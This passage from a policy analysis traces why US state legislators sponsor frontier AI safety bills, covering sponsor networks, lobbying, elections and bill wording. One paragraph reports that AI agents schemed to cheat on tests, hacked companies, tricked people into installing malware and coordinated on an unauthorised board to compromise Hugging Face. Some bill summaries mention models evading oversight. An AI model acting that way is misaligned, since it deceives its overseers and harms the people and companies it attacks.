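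In 2026 Maroney took a different approach with SB 5, an omnibus bill that covers many separate AI topics, including companion chatbots, hiring software, children's social media feeds and labels for AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026) calls him its main author. The Senate passed the bill 32–4 on 21 April with an amendment from Maroney that replaced the whole text, and Lamont signed it.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers frontier AI in one of its 39 sections, which takes up about five of its 74 pages. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risk for reporting, with reasonable cause, that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger. By January 2027, large frontier developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company, and must normally share the reports with directors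 and officers every quarter. The act does not require them to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state.

A court can order a company to stop breaking these rules, but the fine is at most $1,000 per violation. Bores's original bill in New York would have set a fine of $10,000 for each act of retaliation, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that even this was "nothing compared to the resources" of the companies.

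The wording seems to come from California. Connecticut's thresholds for deaths, damage, computing power and revenue are the same as in SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted. The amended New York act has no whistleblower protection that Connecticut could have copied. Unlike California's drafters, Connecticut's put the computing threshold into the definition of a frontier developer, as the law firm Hunton points out, so the section uses the term "frontier model" to define catastrophic risk but never defines that term. California also counts models that evade their developer's or user's control as a source of catastrophic risk. Connecticut's drafters left this out but kept loss of control in the passage on which employees the law protects, so the section reads like a shortened version of a longer text.

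Maroney may have been interested in the subject even though he copied from California. Bores understood it as well as any sponsor, yet Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's final RAISE Act repeats even most of California's legislative findings. Maroney had also been urging states to align their definitions since 2023, partly to make compliance easier for companies, so borrowing from California was consistent with his own advice.

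The order of his bills fits the learning explanation, since he worked on present harms for years before any frontier provision. But their content doesn't change gradually, as it should if learning were the cause. SB 2 was about software that affects people's jobs and loans, and nothing in it leads naturally to engineered weapons. The tactical lesson he most clearly drew from it was that a governor who will veto one large framework may sign a collection of smaller duties. Fortune (2026) reported that lawmakers elsewhere had also moved away from broad bills after governors blocked them. This tactic explains why SB 5 has so many parts, but not why one of them concerns catastrophic risk.

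Frontier AI seems to be a secondary interest for Maroney, and the best explanation for its presence in his bill is that it was borrowed. But a sponsor who cared deeply about catastrophe might also have accepted only whistleblower protection after a veto threat. A draft of his with full safety frameworks would settle the question. The section may not have been his idea. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that it was already in the committee's version, before his floor amendment, and at least twenty senators had signed on to the bill.

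### The frontier sponsors' group chat

The smaller network began with people who already had frontier bills. In the spring of 2025, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew of "maybe 6 or so states" pursuing frontier regulation and that "we're all on a group text". That November, in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he named six states with such efforts: New York, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado.

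Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) later described what was probably the same group, a Signal chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" that Bores founded in 2025. By March 2026 it had nine members, from those six states and Rhode Island. They exchanged bill language and compared what lobbyists were telling them, because Bores had noticed that lobbyists sometimes said different things in different states.

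The chat changed at least one bill. Negotiations over the RAISE Act left Bores and his co-sponsor with a section on independent audits that they considered weakened. Other members of the chat worried that this section would become the most any state could ask for, and partly for that reason the two sponsors removed it and saved the subject for another bill. There is no evidence that the chat led to the audit requirement Illinois later adopted, which Didech had already proposed in his first frontier bill. But the New York decision is a well-documented case of sponsors learning from one another, and what they learned came from work on frontier bills.

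Contact with other sponsors may also make lawmakers more willing to take on hard bills. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, told Axios that the chat made her feel less intimidated about AI bills that would bring intense lobbying. She said that usually only one or two people in a statehouse lead on the subject, and that the work can be very isolating. She was talking about AI bills in general, not frontier AI bills specifically.

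The chat can't explain how the earliest sponsors started, because Wiener and Bores began their frontier bills before it. Wiener introduced his first in 2023. Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote a first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comment.

Lawmakers can also sponsor frontier bills without belonging to the chat. In March 2026 it had no Republicans and no members from Utah, Michigan, Nebraska or Tennessee, which all had frontier bills. Utah's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had another connection to Bores. In October 2025 both joined a bipartisan task force of twelve young lawmakers, with Fiefia and Priestley as co-chairs, according to Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025). Fiefia introduced HB 286 three months later. Bores may have encouraged him, though an advocacy group had helped shape the bill.

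### The September 2026 statement

By autumn 2026, the five sponsors of the enacted laws were acting together in public. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to pace their work under a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties could verify their compliance.

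The five sponsors said they were responding to recent events in which AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Senator Scott Wiener's office added that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sponsors thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, so they appealed to the companies directly, but they insisted that this was no substitute for legislation.

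The sponsors were responding to events that their own laws could not handle, which resembles the learning Peter Hall described in British economic policy. Their laws give states no power to slow AI development. Again, they learned from frontier AI. The statement does not mention deepfakes, discrimination or children, although Mary Edly-Allen and Andrew Gounardes had built their reputations on protecting victims and minors. That omission is evidence against anchoring for those two, at least by 2026.

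### How far the networks overlap

Outsiders can make only a partial comparison. According to Cruz, the Future of Privacy Forum refused to name working-group members beyond the steering committee, so the open letter is the best available list of the other members. Axios named only four of the nine people in the chat.

| Lawmaker | Working group | Frontier chat, March 2026 | Frontier legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
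| Bores, New York | Signed letter | Founder | RAISE Act |
| Wiener, California | No public record | Member | SB 53 |
| Gounardes, New York | No public record | Not named | RAISE Act |
| Didech, Illinois | No public record | Not named | SB 315 |
| Edly-Allen, Illinois | No public record | Not named | SB 315 |
| Priestley, Vermont | Signed letter | Member | Unclear |
| Bauer-Kahan, California | Signed letter | Member | Promised a package |
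| Rodriguez, Colorado | Steering committee | Not named | None on the tracker in March 2026 |
| Maroney, Connecticut | Chair | No member from his state | One section of SB 5 |

Three of the four named members of the chat had signed the working group's letter. Of the five sponsors of the enacted laws, only Bores had signed it. Barry Finegold, Sarah Lightner, Tanya Storer, Jason Zachary, Ken Yager and Josh Becker, who sponsored frontier bills elsewhere or later, did not sign it.

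A missing signature is only weak evidence that a lawmaker wasn't in the working group, because at most about 31 percent of its members signed. If Wiener, Gounardes, Didech and Edly-Allen had all been members, and signing were random, there would be a 23 percent chance that none of them signed.

Membership in a working group doesn't prove that a lawmaker learned anything there. The lists don't show when people joined, how often they attended or what they discussed. People also joined because AI already interested them, so much the same overlap would appear even if they learned nothing. Bores, for example, signed the letter in December 2024, four months after he had drafted the RAISE Act, and he had trained in computer science before that.

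The working group's influence on Bores is easier to see in his bills on present harms. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had based some of his New York consumer bills on what Colorado had passed, and Colorado had used Maroney's Connecticut bill as its model.

Bauer-Kahan is the better candidate for a lawmaker who moved towards frontier AI through her contacts. She signed the working group's letter in 2024 and was in the frontier chat by March 2026. By the time she promised her package of AI bills that October, she had been exchanging views with sponsors of frontier AI bills, including Wiener, for at least seven months. Her work on automated decisions may have brought her into contact with them, though her committee's work on SB 53 could also have done so.

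## Advocates, companies and campaign money

Lawmakers also get bills from people outside the legislature. In Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, two advocacy groups had lobbyists before the 2026 frontier bills appeared, so they probably helped bring those bills about. Who approached whom is much less clear, and there is no sign that the groups looked for lawmakers who had worked on deepfakes, privacy or discrimination.

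### Two groups in three Republican states

The groups are Encode, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, and the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors. Nick Beckstead, who spent seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, leads the Secure AI Project. Both groups hired lobbyists from the same law firm in Nebraska within days of each other in early January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083, the state's frontier bill, on 15 January. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting their own staff's time.

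In Utah, both groups registered lobbyists in the months before Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, and Encode gave his campaign $10,000 a few days before he introduced it. Both groups also registered lobbyists in Tennessee before Jason Zachary and Ken Yager introduced their bill. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for HB 286, then used the results in mass text messages urging people to press their representatives. The two groups run a similar public campaign in Tennessee under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety.

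The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, mainly objects to the groups' ties to left-wing donors. Those ties have little bearing on who wrote the bills, but the outlet drew its account of the lobbying and campaign payments from public records. The same two groups were active in all three states, so they are the most likely source of the wording the three bills share.

The timing is weaker evidence of why the sponsors agreed. All three legislatures begin their sessions in January, so lobbyists register and lawmakers file bills at about the same time. A frontier bill also takes more than a few days to write, so the groups and the senator in Nebraska had probably been talking before the lobbyists registered, and either side could have started the conversation. Encode's gift to Fiefia is also ambiguous, because groups often give money to candidates who already agree with them.

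### Who approached whom

A spokesman for the Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that the group gets "inbound interest" from elected officials, meaning that lawmakers approach it. The group has a reason to say this, since it would rather not look like the author of other people's bills, but the claim may well be true. Fiefia had worked at Google and would have known whom to contact.

Other groups openly recruit sponsors. In 2024 the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, highlighted a news report that it was writing model legislation and identifying lawmakers in more than half a dozen states who might sponsor it in 2025. This fits the outside-supply explanation, in which a group writes a bill and then finds a lawmaker to sponsor it. But the coalition was not an official sponsor of SB 53, and there is no evidence that it recruited any of the frontier sponsors.

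Legislators need more than a finished text to pass a law. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* offers them a complete template on catastrophic risk, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, but New York and Illinois took their wording mainly from California's law, which had already got through a governor's review and industry objections.

Encode and the Secure AI Project were among the official sponsors of California's SB 53, and such sponsors often help write a bill as well as promote it. The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. But Scott Wiener had introduced two frontier bills before SB 53, so the groups' work on it can't have drawn him to the subject. Governor Newsom's working group and the bill's opponents also shaped its contents, so the groups didn't control them.

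New York's RAISE Act had another kind of outside source, California's vetoed SB 1047. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces*, based on an unpublished draft of the act, reports that Alex Bores wanted to revive some of SB 1047's ideas and address the objections to it. Anyone can copy a failed bill, so a lawmaker can get most of a frontier bill from outside without hearing from an advocate. Bores sought out those ideas himself, so his case is closer to learning or selection than to recruitment.

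If advocates had chosen sponsors for their work on present harms, the sponsors would probably have done more of it. Fiefia and Storer had each sponsored a social media law, but Sarah Lightner in Michigan mostly worked on criminal law, and Zachary and Yager have no clear earlier record on technology. The sponsors in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee are Republicans in states that Republicans control. Groups that wanted to pass a bill there needed someone the majority would listen to, and that may have mattered more than experience with AI. The groups might also have approached lawmakers with longer AI records and been turned down. Refusals rarely become public, so this is hard to check.

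### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

Companies were more visible in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital. In April 2026 they were backing rival bills (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if a frontier model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this.

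Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter under the law when it does something highly dangerous. She added that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261 and Daniel Didech's House bill, HB 4705. The child-protection provisions in SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

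A month later both companies supported SB 315, the bill that became law. Moore quotes Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as saying that state laws like these were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". People at the statehouse told him that the industry preferred similar state laws to a patchwork, although both companies would rather have a single federal law. OpenAI therefore had a reason to switch even if its view of catastrophic risk had not changed. Once Illinois seemed likely to pass a law, one close to the California and New York laws would have been easier for OpenAI to accept than an unfamiliar one.

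Neither company got the bill it had first backed. SB 315 left out the child-protection plan that Anthropic had supported, and OpenAI accepted duties that the state can enforce with fines. If one company had supplied the text, the law would probably be closer to what that company had asked for. Anthropic's support for SB 3261, which Edly-Allen filed in February, also doesn't show that the company wrote it. Anthropic may have helped with the text or may have decided to support the bill only after reading it.

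### What a sponsor can learn from negotiating

A company that objects to a clause has to give a reason, and a sponsor who wants to keep the clause has to check whether the reason is good. At an Illinois House hearing on SB 315, industry groups mostly accepted the bill's aims but called its audits premature because no system existed for certifying independent AI auditors. One opponent said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don’t exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session*.

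A sponsor answering that objection needs to know who could carry out such an audit, what they would examine, and how long it would take to find enough auditors. The sponsor can then decide whether to drop, weaken or delay the audit requirement. The final law requires audits only from 2028, which leaves time for auditors to become available, though this objection may not have been the reason for the date.

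A sponsor can learn more when companies disagree, because lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate and a lawmaker with a small staff can't easily check what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, so senators could hear two frontier developers argue about who should pay for a disaster. When both companies make the same objection, it may point to a real difficulty or reflect an interest that all developers share.

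Frontier sponsors can also use their group chat to check lobbyists' claims. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Axios that comparing notes there helps them work out "what is real."

Lawmakers who have never filed an AI bill can learn this way too. The speaker of the Illinois House set up a working group of Democrats to agree on an approach to AI. The group's leader, Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, told Moore that House Democrats were taking a "deep dive" into the Senate's eight AI bills, including SB 315.

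Negotiation can't explain why anyone files a first frontier bill, because it starts only once there is a bill. But a lawmaker who accepted someone else's text might come to understand it well through negotiation by the time it passes, and might then sponsor another. Bargaining over present-harm bills teaches some of the same skills. Edly-Allen had already dealt with technology trade groups over digital replicas, but those talks were about consent and payment for artists and would have taught her little about testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

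### White House pressure and easy votes

Sponsoring a frontier bill can be politically risky for a Republican. In February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Utah lawmakers in a letter that HB 286 was "unfixable", according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). Federal officials had already urged Fiefia in private to abandon it. He was running for the state Senate at the time, so the dispute could also hurt his campaign. The bill died without a final vote.

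The bill failed despite its child-protection plan, even though President Trump's December 2025 order had favoured leaving child safety to the states. Other Republicans could reasonably conclude that a bill on chatbots and children was politically safe unless it added duties for frontier developers. If they then sponsored only bills on present harms, their records would look the same as those of lawmakers whose early bills had settled their view of AI.

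MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida, and reports that a threat to withhold federal broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that year. But some Republicans disagreed with the White House. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that a state could regulate AI and still encourage innovation. PYMNTS adds that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed federal plans to override state AI laws.

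Voting for SB 315 in Illinois looks almost risk-free by comparison. Democrats control the legislature, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. But those votes followed months of talks that had removed many of the reasons to object. Edly-Allen and Didech had put their names to frontier bills earlier, when they could not know how the companies or their colleagues would react.

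### Bores's defeat and Wiener's victory

Two frontier sponsors ran for Congress in 2026. Bores ran in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The main outside group opposing him was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*.

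Leading the Future targeted Bores partly because of the RAISE Act, but it did not always mention the act in its advertisements. It spent $1 million on one that attacked his past work at Palantir and called him a hypocrite for wanting rules on AI. The advertisement's makers apparently expected Democratic voters to dislike Palantir more than they disliked AI regulation. Bores has said that he left Palantir over its work for the federal immigration enforcement agency.

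Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39 percent to 35 percent, with 98 percent of ballot scanners reporting. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* reports that the AI industry spent roughly $8 million against him. It also cites a Politico tally of around $18 million spent in his favour by super PACs linked to Anthropic and another funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives a lower total of roughly $20 million for all AI interest groups, perhaps because it counted fewer committees. By the figures in City & State, Bores's outside supporters spent more than twice as much as the AI group opposing him, so his defeat is poor evidence that industry money can beat a sponsor of frontier AI legislation.

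Wiener did better in San Francisco, where he ran for the seat Nancy Pelosi was leaving. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election, whatever their party. In an early count of the June primary, Wiener had 41 percent and Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat, had 28 percent (48 Hills, *Chan and Wiener will face off in November*, 2026). Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the general election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). With an estimated 57 percent of votes counted, Wiener led by 97,876 to 78,594 (Lopez, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*, 2026). Chan expected the gap to narrow in later counts but no longer saw a way to win.

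The money in Wiener's race is harder to sort by side. 48 Hills, a progressive local outlet that favoured Chan, describes the technology and property industries as backing Wiener. If so, sponsoring a frontier law did not turn the whole technology industry against him. Saikat Chakrabarti, a third candidate, spent more than $8 million on his own campaign and was eliminated in June.

| | Bores | Wiener |
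|---|---|---|
| Election | Democratic primary, June 2026 | General election against another Democrat, November 2026 |
| Result | Lost, 35% to 39%; 98% of scanners reporting | Won, 55.5% to 44.5%; about 57% of votes counted |
| Spending by AI groups against | About $8 million | Unclear |
| Outside spending in favour | About $18 million | Technology and property industries; amount unclear |
| Opponent's best-known supporters | Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul | Pelosi |

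### Why the two results say little about AI policy

Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, and Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, more than four months before the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, so she probably did not support Lasher because she opposed frontier laws. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to follow the lead of "either" of the two big AI companies on protecting children, so he did not treat his win as a vote against regulating AI.

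The San Francisco candidates disagreed most clearly about housing, according to Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026). After Chan conceded, Wiener said he was ready to work on housing, health care and transit. Lopez doesn't report him mentioning AI.

Bores's four-point loss to Lasher doesn't show whether the RAISE Act, with all the attention and money it brought, helped or hurt him. Without it, he might have lost by six points, or by only two. To find out which, a researcher would need to know how voters made up their minds, or to compare many sponsors of frontier AI bills with similar candidates who had no such bill. Two races with different opponents, electorates and local issues can't provide that comparison.

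The campaign money came after Bores and Wiener sponsored their bills, so it can't explain why they did, but it could influence who sponsors the next ones. The $8 million spent against Bores is about 160 times what Encode and the Secure AI Project spent on lobbying in Nebraska that winter, and Axios reports that AI super PACs are also spending record sums against state candidates who want tougher rules. An ambitious lawmaker might decide that another deepfake bill is safer, or might see the $18 million spent on Bores's behalf and decide that a frontier bill attracts powerful supporters as well as opponents. In California, the next sponsor will have to be someone other than Wiener, who is leaving the state Senate for Congress.

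## How frontier bills are worded

If the anchoring explanation is right, lawmakers' early bills should shape the wording of their later ones. A senator who began with deepfakes would describe catastrophic risk as a harm to consumers or children, even in a frontier bill. Several 2026 frontier bills do cover child safety alongside biological weapons. But they read like frontier bills with child safety added, and a record on present harms doesn't predict which frontier sponsors chose this combination.

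### Two types of frontier bill

Massachusetts S 2630 and Illinois SB 3312 deal only with catastrophic risk ("pure" bills). Utah HB 286, Illinois SB 3261 and HB 4705, Nebraska LB 1083 and Tennessee HB 1898 combine it with child protection ("mixed" bills).

Two Illinois bills make a good comparison. Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3312, as introduced, is a pure frontier bill. The mixed bill is Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Edly-Allen carried it in the Senate as SB 3261.

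| | SB 3312 (pure) | HB 4705 (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Document the company must publish | "frontier AI framework" | "public safety and child protection plan" |
| Definition of that document | "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" | "documented technical and organizational protocol to manage, assess, and mitigate covered risks" |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, and companies with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbot has at least 1 million monthly users |
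| Incidents to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, and deaths or injuries of minors resulting from a child safety risk |
| Outside audit | None | Every year, for large frontier developers |

The two definitions differ by little more than one word. "Covered risks" are catastrophic risks plus child safety risks. A child safety risk is the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a human did it. The harm can be death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

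Although HB 4705 also covered children, it was stricter about catastrophic risk than SB 3312, which covers only catastrophic risk. HB 4705 would have banned large frontier developers from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. SB 3312 has no such ban. HB 4705 would also have required a report whenever somebody stole a frontier model's weights, whereas SB 3312 required one only if the theft led to death or injury.

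SB 3312 was taken almost directly from California's law. One clause, on federal rules that could substitute for the state's own, still refers to reports made "to the State of California". An Illinois House bill, HB 4799, even had the same title as the California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the summary in ISACo's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). So an Illinois lawmaker who wanted a frontier bill that winter had at least two ready designs to choose from.

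The mixed design had also spread between states. The text of Utah's HB 286 printed on 19 January 2026 defines a covered risk in exactly the same words as HB 4705 and has nearly the same definition of a child safety risk. Under the Utah bill, however, a company would have had to report an incident in which its chatbot caused a child severe emotional distress, while in Illinois it had to plan for that harm but did not have to report it. Utah's definition of catastrophic risk also requires only "assistance" with a weapon, while the Illinois bills require "expert-level assistance".

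### Which sponsors chose which type

Anchoring predicts that sponsors with a record on present harms will favour mixed bills. The bills fit this prediction poorly. Edly-Allen, who had worked on deepfakes since 2023, filed one mixed bill and one pure bill on the same day. Barry Finegold had sponsored a bill on generative AI and discrimination in 2023, but the Massachusetts bill that grew out of his proposal is pure, although a committee chose its final wording. Didech, who had no known AI bill before his first frontier bill, later moved to a mixed one. Tanya Storer in Nebraska fits the prediction best, since she had sponsored a law on minors' social media accounts. Doug Fiefia in Utah fits it loosely.

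A bill's date predicts its type better than its sponsor's record does. Michigan's HB 4668, from June 2025, was a pure bill by a Republican. All five mixed bills date from early 2026, just after President Trump's December order made an exception for child safety. Anyone drafting a frontier bill for a Republican legislature that January had a new reason to mention children in the title. The order was probably not the only reason for the mixed bills, since chatbots were also in the news and in many other bills that year.

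Advocates helped shape the Utah bill and lobbied for frontier bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, so the wording is weaker evidence of any sponsor's view of AI. A sponsor's choice between two finished texts is still some evidence of that view, but less than if the sponsor had written the text.

### From HB 3506 to SB 315

Didech sponsored two frontier bills, HB 3506 in 2025 and HB 4705 in 2026, and then took over a third, SB 315, when it reached the House in May 2026, sixteen months after the first. Only HB 4705 covers child protection. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records no House amendments to SB 315, so the Illinois General Assembly's Senate-passed text is the one that became law.

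| | HB 3506 (2025) | HB 4705 (2026) | SB 315 (law, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Threshold for coverage | Computing power worth $100 million for one model | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Child protection | None | Plans, risk assessments and incident reports | None |
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | None | Yes | None |
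| Yearly audit | Yes; developer publishes the report | Yes; the attorney general may inspect the report | Yes, from 2028; developer publishes a redacted report |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois HB 3506 opens with findings about weapons of mass destruction and about models that cause serious harm "with limited human intervention". The bill mentions consumers once, in praise of developers who lower the price of using their models, and does not mention children.

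HB 4705 keeps most of this structure, and in several places the child-protection part looks like a later addition:

- The findings describe hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no danger to children.
- The audit section, much of which repeats HB 3506 word for word, tells the auditor to check the company's "public safety plan". Everywhere else the document is a "public safety and child protection plan".
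- The definition of a child safety risk covers only chatbots that a frontier developer runs on its own model. Yet the duty to plan for that risk falls on every large chatbot provider. Read literally, a company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model would have to publish a plan for a risk that, by definition, it cannot create.

The third oddity most strongly suggests that the drafter began with frontier developers and extended the bill to other chatbot companies without revising the definition. A lawmaker who had set out to regulate companion chatbots probably wouldn't have left out companies that rent their models. The fines also suggest that the drafter began with frontier developers, since a frontier developer could be fined twenty times as much as a chatbot provider for breaking the rules.

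HB 4705's findings include a sentence, also found in California's SB 53, about aligning incentives to "protect consumers" and draw on industry expertise. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had no earlier AI bill of his own on present harms, so consumer language in a frontier bill can come from a template rather than from the sponsor's earlier bills.

Anchoring can't easily explain this sequence. Didech's earlier bill, HB 3506, dealt only with frontier AI, and a habit of thinking about child safety should have shaped that bill too. Coalition-building explains the sequence better. HB 3506 had stalled in April 2025, and a bill that protected children gave more colleagues a reason to sign. Didech may also have been worried about chatbots after a year of reports about teenagers' suicides. His few public comments don't settle his motive. Illinois Radio Network reported that he described HB 4705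 as guardrails for risks to public safety. If he had added protections for children to win votes, he might have been expected to mention them, though a short radio item could easily have left that out.

The coalition needed the addition only briefly. The House sent HB 4705 back to its Rules Committee on 27 March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). SB 315 took its title and most of its definitions from the pure SB 3312 and added the yearly audit found in both of Didech's bills.

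SB 315 lacks HB 4705's child-protection plan and some of its rules on catastrophe, including the ban on unreasonably risky models. HB 4705 would also have made developers explain how they manage the danger of using their own models for AI research, which might lead to a system that improves itself. SB 315 covers only internal use in general, and its one example is models that get around oversight. So besides separating child safety from catastrophe, the negotiators went back to a milder text and strengthened it in a few places.

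### How Edly-Allen's language changed

In 2023, Edly-Allen promoted her first deepfake bill by talking about identifiable people. Illinois Senate Democrats quoted her on the need to "protect victims of this digital harassment". She said that people used fake pornography to "harass, humiliate, or blackmail" and that the targets were disproportionately women and LGBTQ people. The bill would give victims the right to sue the wrongdoer.

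Her statement on SB 315 in May 2026 had none of these. She compared AI to the "Wild Wild West", according to Illinois Senate Democrats, and asked for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". She talked about transparency, accountability and public safety. At the signing in July, Illinois Senate Democrats reported, she also spoke of a duty to confront "the catastrophic risks associated with the systems". Neither statement mentions an individual victim, a child or a consumer.

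She kept one argument from 2023, that the law had fallen behind technology. That year she said new technologies were "being rapidly developed" to imitate people, and in 2026 she said AI was "advancing rapidly" with few guardrails. This is some continuity, but nearly every sponsor of a technology bill makes the same argument.

The change in her language is weak evidence against anchoring, because sponsors describe their current bill and SB 315 contains nothing about children. In April, when she still had a mixed bill, she presented it together with SB 3312 and a third bill, on AI features for minors. Cutinello summed up the three as measures to protect children and reduce cybersecurity risks. Her emphasis had changed by May, when the bill changed. The sentence about a preventable catastrophe also appears, almost word for word, in three of her caucus's press releases, so a staff member may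 have written it. Her unscripted answers to questions about catastrophic risk would be a better test.

SB 315 borrows directly from a law on present harms in one place. Like SB 3312 before it, it takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, an Illinois law about digital replicas of people. This is weak evidence of a connection, because drafters adapting California's text needed a definition from Illinois law and this one was available. The definition also has very little effect, because the law's duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model.

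The consumer language around SB 315 came mostly from the Senate Democrats as a group. They passed the bill in a package with others on ticket bots, rent-setting software and the use of AI to grade students. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Bill Cunningham described the package as "consumer protections, data privacy, child safety and transparency in schools". The summary above Schweikert's (2026) report, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, lists consumer protection, education and transparency, but does not mention that one of the eight bills was about mass death. A search of public statements would therefore find consumer language connected to SB 315, but that language describes the package and is not the sponsor's own framing of the bill.

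### Why Becker's announcement mentions consumers

Josh Becker's announcement of 4 December 2026 looks like better evidence for anchoring. His office called the proposal "AI pacing legislation to protect consumers", and his earlier bills were ordinary consumer bills. His deepfake bill, SB 1142, would fine a creator $5,000 per incident if the victim won a defamation case, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

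But in the sentence below the headline, Senator Josh Becker's office promised "safeguards against rapidly escalating AI capabilities", which presents the models themselves as the danger. "Pacing" also comes from the frontier debate, and Bores and colleagues had used it in their September statement.

Becker's office referred to consumers, though it could have used the wording of Newsom's November recommendations, which had justified a cap on self-improving AI as a way "to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm", as Newsroom America reported.

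Habit or Becker's reputation for consumer protection could explain that choice of word. The legislature's structure also encourages it, since a senator planning another frontier bill could expect it to go to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard SB 53.

Anchoring should affect what a bill does as well as how its sponsor describes it. If Becker's bills contain refunds, opt-outs or a right for users to sue, his earlier work has probably shaped his view of frontier AI. If the bills' duties concern how companies build and shut down models, as KTVU's report suggests, the headline probably reflects only how the bills were presented.

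### Does adding child protection help?

For supporters of frontier laws, combining child protection with rules on catastrophe in one bill could help or hurt those rules. Child protection may attract lawmakers who would never sign on to a bill about biological weapons, and so help the rules survive. Or it may shift hearings and amendments towards the harm that lawmakers already understand, until the rules on catastrophe are dropped.

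Edly-Allen's two bills come close to a natural experiment on the first possibility. Both went to the same subcommittee on 18 February. By 27 February the mixed bill, SB 3261, had seven co-sponsors, including a Republican, Sue Rezin, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, while the pure bill, SB 3312, had none. SB 3312 gained its first co-sponsor on 10 April, the day after a hearing on both bills, and had ten by mid-May, all Democrats, according to its own record.

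This favours the idea that child protection widens support, but six of the seven signed SB 3261 on the same day, 26 February, apparently in response to an organised request. Edly-Allen or her allies may simply have been collecting names for the mixed bill first.

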